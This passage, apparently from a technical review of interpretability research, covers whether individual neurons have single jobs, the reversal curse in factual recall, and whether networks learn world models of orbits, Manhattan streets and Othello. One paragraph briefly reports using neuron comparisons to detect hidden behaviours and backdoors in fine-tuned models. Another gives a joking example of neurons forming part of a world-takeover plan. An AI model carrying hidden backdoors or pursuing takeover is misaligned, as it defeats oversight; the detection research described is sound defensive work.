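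A neuron's positive and negative poles can have different jobs. A neuron that is strongly positive for boats and strongly negative for tax law would count as two poles with one job each, although it is polysemantic by the older standard. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles, and in many of those the two jobs may differ. This matters little for GPT-2 XL, because its activations hardly go below zero.

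Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer figure for comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Examined | 307,200 neurons | 500 neurons | Preliminary audits |
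| Standard | Description accounts for over half the variation in activation | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 2023 standard was much stricter. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers measured how well predictions based on that description matched the neuron's real activations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports 5,203 neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variance. A description can correctly identify what a neuron responds to and still fail this test. If a neuron fires three times as strongly for the *Titanic* as for a canoe, "boats" is a fair summary, but predictions that treat all boats alike will miss much of the variation.

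Sampling error on 500 neurons is about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. But both the tools and the standard changed, and we can't tell from these two figures how much each contributed. Scoring the new descriptions in the old way would show how much of the rise came from the tools. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is important but overstated in places, also warns in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable.

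Cammarata advises against relying on a single score, because the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations the researcher counts. One neuron, for example, activates most strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. His tools can also make a neuron's jobs seem less related than they are. They listed several unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron, but missed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", because they looked only at earlier text. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

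### The technical paper and independent tests

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper, which appeared on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

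They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. But under the loss formula, Gopher's loss is only 1.3% higher than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla was clearly the better model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the discarded activations contribute somewhat to the model's predictions.

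Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the neuron's firings by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is rather easy, since even a description as crude as "boats" would rule out most random text. Passages that nearly fit the description would be harder. A more demanding test measured the damage to the original model's predictions when a neuron was switched off, then how much of it was repaired by supplying activations that the second model had guessed from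 the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage considered repairable.

The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that a description holds on new inputs, at least for the neuron's strongest responses. Tigges and colleagues say their descriptions are less precise for weaker responses.

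Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. But both Qwen models are public, so other researchers can check the claims.

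Some of the support comes from outside the company. Arora, Wu and colleagues found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In another test, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs.

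In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This suggests that a neuron's output can be simple even when its inputs look like a jumble. It doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one job, since a neuron might still serve different purposes on different occasions.

A less favourable result came on 28 November, when inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families showed the same pattern, with the number needed rising by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1.

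The 7.8% in Goodfire's paper also leaves out a "shared expert", a group of neurons active for every token. With that group included, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together could achieve the same loss with 12%. Neither measurement tests whether each neuron has one main job, and a study of the 90% claim was still to come.

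### What remains after naming the neurons

Even if nearly every neuron has a sensible description, a person may not be able to use them all. The largest Gemma 3 needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take about 33 days without sleep. Cammarata expects AI agents to do most of this work. He also thinks it will get easier over time, because understanding a neuron narrows down what the neurons connected to it could be doing.

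Other critics doubt that the essay brings researchers much closer to understanding whole models. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, though this figure is presumably a judgement rather than a measurement.

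Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they are about different things. Saying that a neuron detects V shapes describes what it responds to, but not how earlier layers find a V or what later layers do with it. Such descriptions are also less exact than the formulas for the modular addition network, which could replace most of that network's neurons at once without reducing its accuracy. A leading model has millions of neurons, so small errors in many descriptions could add up to a poor account of the whole model.

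Nanda worries that descriptions of individual neurons can miss what the neurons do in combination. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Correct descriptions of both neurons would not reveal this, and there are far too many combinations to test.

The descriptions also depend on which text researchers examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the field's original aims was to predict behaviour in untested situations. If a neuron has a second role that appears only in such situations, a search through ordinary text would miss it, and the neuron would seem to have only one.

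A partial account may be enough for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had performed worse than probes. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that require training. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions to find deliberately hidden behaviours, including backdoors. An auditor would need both sets of weights to do the same.

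## The reversal curse: facts recalled in one direction only

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". In 2023 GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it could not say who her son was. A fact connects two things, so a list of the neurons that respond to each of them would not explain how a model stores the connection.

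### Invented people and celebrity parents

To control what the models had seen, Berglund and colleagues invented people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Every training sentence put the name before the description for 30 of these people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, in case these examples helped the models learn that facts are reversible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all the sentences and then asked it about the first two groups in new words.

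| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

All-or-nothing scoring could have hidden partial learning, as in the arithmetic tests, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs, on models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

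For the test to be fair, the reversed statement also has to follow from the original. "A cat is an animal" does not imply that an animal is a cat, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a sentence may not give a valid test. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each was meant to fit only one person.

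Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real facts by asking it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for each parent's child, it answered correctly in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success.

This result is harder to interpret. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score for naming the parent in those pairs is automatically 100%. An obscure parent's name is also a poor clue to the child, since other people may share it. GPT-4's developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals, although Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Above all, outsiders do not know how often the training text put the parent first.

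The experiment with invented people has a different weakness, because it used fine-tuning instead of pretraining. But Berglund and colleagues cite two other studies that support its result. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic facts and found that the models completely failed to reverse them. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that stated a fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples that stated it in the opposite order.

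### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

Most models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, which makes the failure more puzzling. Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about a person in the prompt, after three solved examples, and asked the reverse question. GPT-3 scored 100% at every size and in both directions, except for one score of 96.67% from the smallest model.

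In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash about Berglund's invented celebrities, either by fine-tuning it or by putting the whole dataset in its prompt. For each description, they checked which of four names the model gave the highest probability. With the data in the prompt, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, although guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model always favoured names that had followed a description in training, whichever description it was given.

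The difference likely arises because attention heads can fetch either the name or the description when the sentence is in the prompt. If the model saw the sentence only in training, it has to rely on how training changed its weights.

The contrast between prompting and fine-tuning is not absolute. The prompt had a smaller advantage with nonsense statements like "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles, but not the reverse, may still connect eagles with birds if other sentences mention that eagles have wings. Some models cannot reverse a fact even when it is in the prompt. According to *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), the older GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name when it had to reverse a statement about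 a father and son.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the curse as one case of a wider weakness. Rats that explore a maze when they are not hungry ignore the food in it, but run straight to it when they are hungry later. The researchers argue that language models, by contrast, mostly learn only what helps with the task they are training on. Models may therefore fail to use a fact in another language or combine it with a second fact, just as they fail to reverse it. A system that retrieved the original text and added it to the prompt did better on many such tests, but the researchers made sure it retrieved the right text, which a real search engine would not always do.

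### Why training leaves one direction empty

Berglund and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the reversal curse arises because models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the name comes first, so the model is trained to predict the film from the name but never the name from the film. They did not test this explanation.

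In principle, a model that has learned a fact in the forward direction has enough information to answer the reverse question. Suppose it gives a description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of 29 other names. If all the names are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the right name a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 29 × 0.001), or about 95%, given the description. But the model would have to try all 30 names to work this out, and next-token training does not teach it to do that before it writes an answer.

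*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the explanation is right for a very simple transformer, with one layer and fixed attention. Its weights act like a table with a row for each name in a question and a column for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's row and Bob's column. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on Bob's row, where the entries for Alice and every other wife are still equal, so the model is no more likely to answer "Alice" than any other wife's name.

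The best test so far on larger models is *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which changed what the models had to predict in training. In one method, the models filled in blanks using the text on both sides, as the older model BERT does. In the other, they still predicted the next token, but before each full sentence came a copy with some words blanked out, so a model could see "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" before it had to write the name. The researchers also repeated both methods without ever blanking out the first item in the fact, so that the model never had to work it out from the second. The table gives the share of reverse questions the models answered correctly.

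| Facts | Ordinary next-token training | Next-token training with a blanked copy | Filling in blanks | First item never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% | 0% |

The last column is good evidence for the proposed cause, because removing one kind of prediction removed the whole ability. The two successful methods are harder to compare with each other, because in the last two rows one used Gemma-3 4B and the other a much smaller BERT. In the test with symbols, practice with facts in both directions also helped little. The models saw 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one, and ordinary training still failed on the reverse of the 200.

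Even the successful models appeared to store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for the two were far apart. In the models trained with blanked copies, a linear probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts, although such a probe could miss a more complicated connection.

Anthropic reportedly found another case of separate storage in Claude, but accounts conflict. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* describes one mechanism for knowing that bananas are yellow and an unconnected one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* instead describes different mechanisms for the true statement "bananas are yellow" and the false one "bananas are red". Both articles draw on a report in MIT Technology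 Review, and neither explains how Anthropic identified the mechanisms. Either version would help explain how a model can contradict itself about a simple fact.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Attempts to edit individual facts also suggest that models store them in one direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to measure how much each internal state contributes to a correct answer. In a prompt like "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", the states important for recalling the fact were at the last token of the name. The neurons in early and middle layers mattered most, according to the summary of the finding in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024).

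Meng's team then built an editing method called ROME. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains it with the example of making a model answer "England" instead of "France" to the Macron prompt. ROME treats the output weights of one layer, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key, *k*, is the list of neuron activations at the end of Macron's name, and the new value, *v*, is an output that leads the model to say "England". ROME adds a correction Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. The simplest correction that does this is

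Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

This correction makes the layer's output for *k* exactly *v* and leaves its output for any key at right angles to *k* unchanged. ROME uses a refined version that disturbs other facts less.

The edit is tied to the key for Macron. A question that starts from England produces a different key, so the edit may not affect the answer. Berglund and colleagues note that Meng's edits worked in only one direction.

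Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at the sites that causal tracing had identified, especially in the middle layers. They tested ROME on thousands of facts, and its edits carried over to new wordings without spreading much to other subjects. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model GPT-J the new fact every time but made it get nearly 90% of questions about neighbouring subjects wrong.

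But a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored at that site. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that locating a fact by causal tracing does not show which layer is best to edit. An edit to one layer may override a fact that the model retrieves elsewhere. ROME is therefore strong evidence that a small change to the weights can change an answer, but much weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored.

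### Room for billions of facts

Models have enough space to store facts in both directions. In their series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimate that language models can store two bits of knowledge per parameter. They measured this on controlled sets of three-part facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.).

With synthetic facts, researchers can calculate how much information a model has to store. For example, if they assign each person one of 256 cities at random, each assignment contains log₂ 256, or 8, bits. A model that recalls the cities of a million people must hold 8 million bits, because it could not have guessed the answers. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the capacity per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found two bits per parameter, even after reducing the precision of each parameter to 8 bits.

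By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they reckon is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Picking one of 1,000 celebrities takes about 10 bits, so even at the lower figure of 2 bits per parameter, storing the reverse answers for all 1,573 of Berglund's pairs would need only about 8,000 parameters.

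A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. In an earlier part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that a fact must appear in varied wordings during training before a model can reliably retrieve it. If the fact always appears in the same sentence, the model may learn to complete that sentence without being able to answer a question about the fact. Rewording is not enough if the order stays the same. In the reversal experiments, Berglund's 30 wordings of each fact did not help models answer the reverse questions.

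### Training on the missing direction

The most direct remedy is to put the missing order into the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order. They kept names and other chosen phrases intact, so "Daphne Barrington" would not become "Barrington Daphne". With the same total computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models with standard training.

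Lampinen and Chaudhry's team used the model's ability to draw conclusions from text in its prompt to improve its fine-tuning. They had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions that followed from the training sentences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. This raised the score on Berglund's reversed questions from near zero to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. The method still requires someone to decide in advance which kinds of conclusion to add.

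Ma and colleagues tried to avoid training on reversed facts. Their theory predicted that sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" would help, even though they contain no information about her marriage. Gradient descent tends towards the simplest table of weights that fits the data, and once the table links each name to itself, the simplest version also links Bob back to Alice. The method worked as predicted in the one-layer transformer.

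It worked less well in Llama-3.2-1B. The simple sentences failed, and the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. When the researchers instead wrote "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the forward facts six times, the model answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. It reached nearly 100% with one-token names but only 10% with three-token names. The theory does not yet explain this difference.

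### Whether large models still have the problem

The gap in recent models is much smaller for facts from ordinary text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it from the preceding text of the article. They then asked about each stored fact without that text. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering shrank its gap from nine percentage points to two.

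Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in a multiple-choice test, but the options put the missing name in the prompt. A model that sees "Tom Cruise" among four options can recall who his mother is and pick him, even if it has stored no connection from her to him. The result therefore does not establish Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the models have the connection in both directions and merely struggle to recall it in one. Lampinen and Chaudhry's team did not show the options to their fine-tuned model, which may partly explain why it did so badly.

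Reasoning may help in a similar way, if a model writes down possible answers and checks each one in the direction it has learned. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning also improves recall in general, because the extra tokens give the model more computation and the related facts it writes down make the right answer easier to retrieve. But if the model invents some of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

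GPT-5's score of 74% does not show that it can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order, because Calderon and colleagues defined each fact's direction by a single Wikipedia article, and other pages may well state the same fact the other way round. The curse still appears when researchers control the training data. In 2026, ordinary training left Gemma-3 4B and Llama-3.2-1B scoring near zero on reversed questions about facts they had seen in one order.

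Large collections of text therefore probably hide the problem more than they solve it. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of tokens cannot remove it, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. The recent controlled tests used fairly small models, so a much larger one might do better, but Berglund and colleagues saw no improvement up to 175 billion parameters. The problem is most likely to affect a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, where a fact may appear only once. If users could ask about a fact in either direction, putting the relevant document in the prompt would be safer.

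## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without the law of gravity

A network may predict a process accurately without having learned the rule behind it. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they had that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. A network trained on the positions of planets might learn the shapes of their orbits, the law of gravity, or neither.

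Researchers say a network has a world model when it has learned the process that produced its training data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for an understandable model of that process. For a board game, this means the position of the pieces and the rules for changing it. For planets, it means their masses, positions and velocities, and the law of gravity.

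### Forces that do not follow Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, so its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

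They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For the orbits in our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 9,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions.

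| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and it estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The regression found Newton's law from these estimates all five times.

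Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the formulas may vary only because no short formula fits the predictions well.

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the path alone is not enough to work out the size of the force. The researchers allowed for this by supplying two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the regression still did not find Newton's law.

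Three commercial reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly, although their training text must have contained Newton's law many times. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and ten true force values, which were not labelled as forces. This test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive-bias probe. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. If a network has learned a world model, it should favour rules based on that model when it learns a new task. The test examines the network's answers after this further training, whereas a linear probe examines its activations.

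The test is easiest to follow in one of their simpler experiments, in which a walker moves along a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and can go left, go right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2. After training a network to predict the walker's next move, the researchers test it as follows:

1. They assign 0 or 1 to each position at random.
2. They fine-tune the network on 100 examples, each consisting of a sequence of moves and the number assigned to its final position.
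3. They record the fine-tuned network's answers for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with new random numbers, starting from the original network each time, until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. They compare the copies' answers for pairs of sequences.

Every copy should give the same answer for two sequences that end at the same position, but the answers should match only about half the time for sequences that end at different positions. The transformer scored 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), even though the move it assigned the highest probability was always legal.

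For planets, the researchers replaced the random numbers with simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. They then compared the network with a program that was given those quantities directly. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states of a solar system, and its outputs often differed when two states were very similar.

The walker experiment suggests a reason. At positions 2, 3 and 4 every move is legal, so a network can predict the next legal move without distinguishing them. The transformer did confuse positions with the same legal moves more often than positions with different legal moves.

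### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Some of the same researchers had already found that a model can make accurate predictions without a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north" or "southeast". They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training.

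The researchers point out that making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. So the researchers also tested whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination was the same. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1, and the random-walk network scored 0.50.

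They then tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. Their program added a false street only when no real street could account for a direction. Even so, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct routes with errors inserted at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

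The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of each network's chosen turns with random legal ones. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network had never seen a taxi leave the best route, whereas random walks contain many wrong turns. When the detours used the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the random-walk network's score at 75% fell further, to 51%.

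### The board inside an Othello network

The strongest evidence that networks can learn world models comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To find a legal move, a player must know the colours of the discs on the board, but a record of the game lists only the squares played.

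Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw only the lists of squares, but just 0.01% of the moves it predicted for new games were illegal. It hadn't simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

A small neural network used as a probe could read the contents of the squares from the transformer's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a transformer with random weights. Linear probes, which classified discs as black or white, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the transformer instead represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is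 or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right for up to 99.6% of squares.

Both teams then edited the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the activations to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' earlier edits worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

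The board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network probably has shortcuts for finding them. But the same edits changed its moves even late in the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a readable board in transformers with only one layer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence from seven types of language model.

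### How a network can have a board and not use it

Vafa and colleagues' own Othello networks scored poorly on the inductive-bias probe, which measures whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new from a few examples. This result is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that a network uses the board to choose its next move. Training on legal moves rewards using the board to choose moves, but not using it to learn new tasks. The reversal curse is similar, in that a model can use a fact in the direction it saw in training and fail in the other.

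The network may also store only enough information about the board to predict legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello networks to write out the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

However, the probe can make a network look worse than it is. An Othello transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 for treating identical boards alike and 0.84 for telling different boards apart, while the pretrained one scored 0.70 and 0.62. Yet pretraining raised accuracy on a new task, judging whether black or white had more discs, from 75% to 96%, so the pretrained transformer had evidently learned something reusable about the board.

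Varied training data seems to help. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks that Li's team had trained. The network trained on random games continued almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### A second look at the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

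They also edited the taxi's position in the activations to move it to another intersection. When the new intersection was one move from the destination, the network chose that move in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the direction for a random intersection instead. The network therefore uses the map to choose its turns.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to superposition. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger. This is most likely when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Those conditions applied to 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the test used to draw the impossible map.

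When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout each ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With forced detours, the success rate rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

The impossible map therefore poorly reflected what the random-walk network had stored. But two networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes could plan excellent routes with much poorer internal maps. The researchers could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in these networks with the same reliability.

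### Getting a transformer to compute forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours. When Liu's team tried to read the coordinates from the trained network's representations of these tokens, R² was only 0.86. The network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance without an accurate map of space.

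Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers ordinary numerical coordinates. At first, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks much better at recovering from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, they predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used tokens.

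When these networks could see 100 earlier positions, they still represented Kepler's ellipse more accurately than Newton's force. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When the researchers restricted the networks to the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

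Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, suppose a planet moves around the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is also 1. With a time step of 0.2, its last two positions might be (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

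A network that accurately predicts a third position from only two must therefore calculate something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. This makes the R² of 0.999 less surprising. The restriction to two positions also came from researchers who already knew Newton's laws, and it worked because the sun had the same mass in every orbit. In Vafa's simulations, the sun's mass varied tenfold. Two positions would not be enough there, because the strength of the sun's pull cannot be calculated from them.

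The result shows that the failure is not inherent in transformers. It also shows that accurate prediction does not by itself favour Newton's law, since the networks that saw more positions predicted orbits better. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's law would cope better with situations unlike its training data. A good check would be to fine-tune their two-position network on a few forces and test it on unfamiliar orbits.

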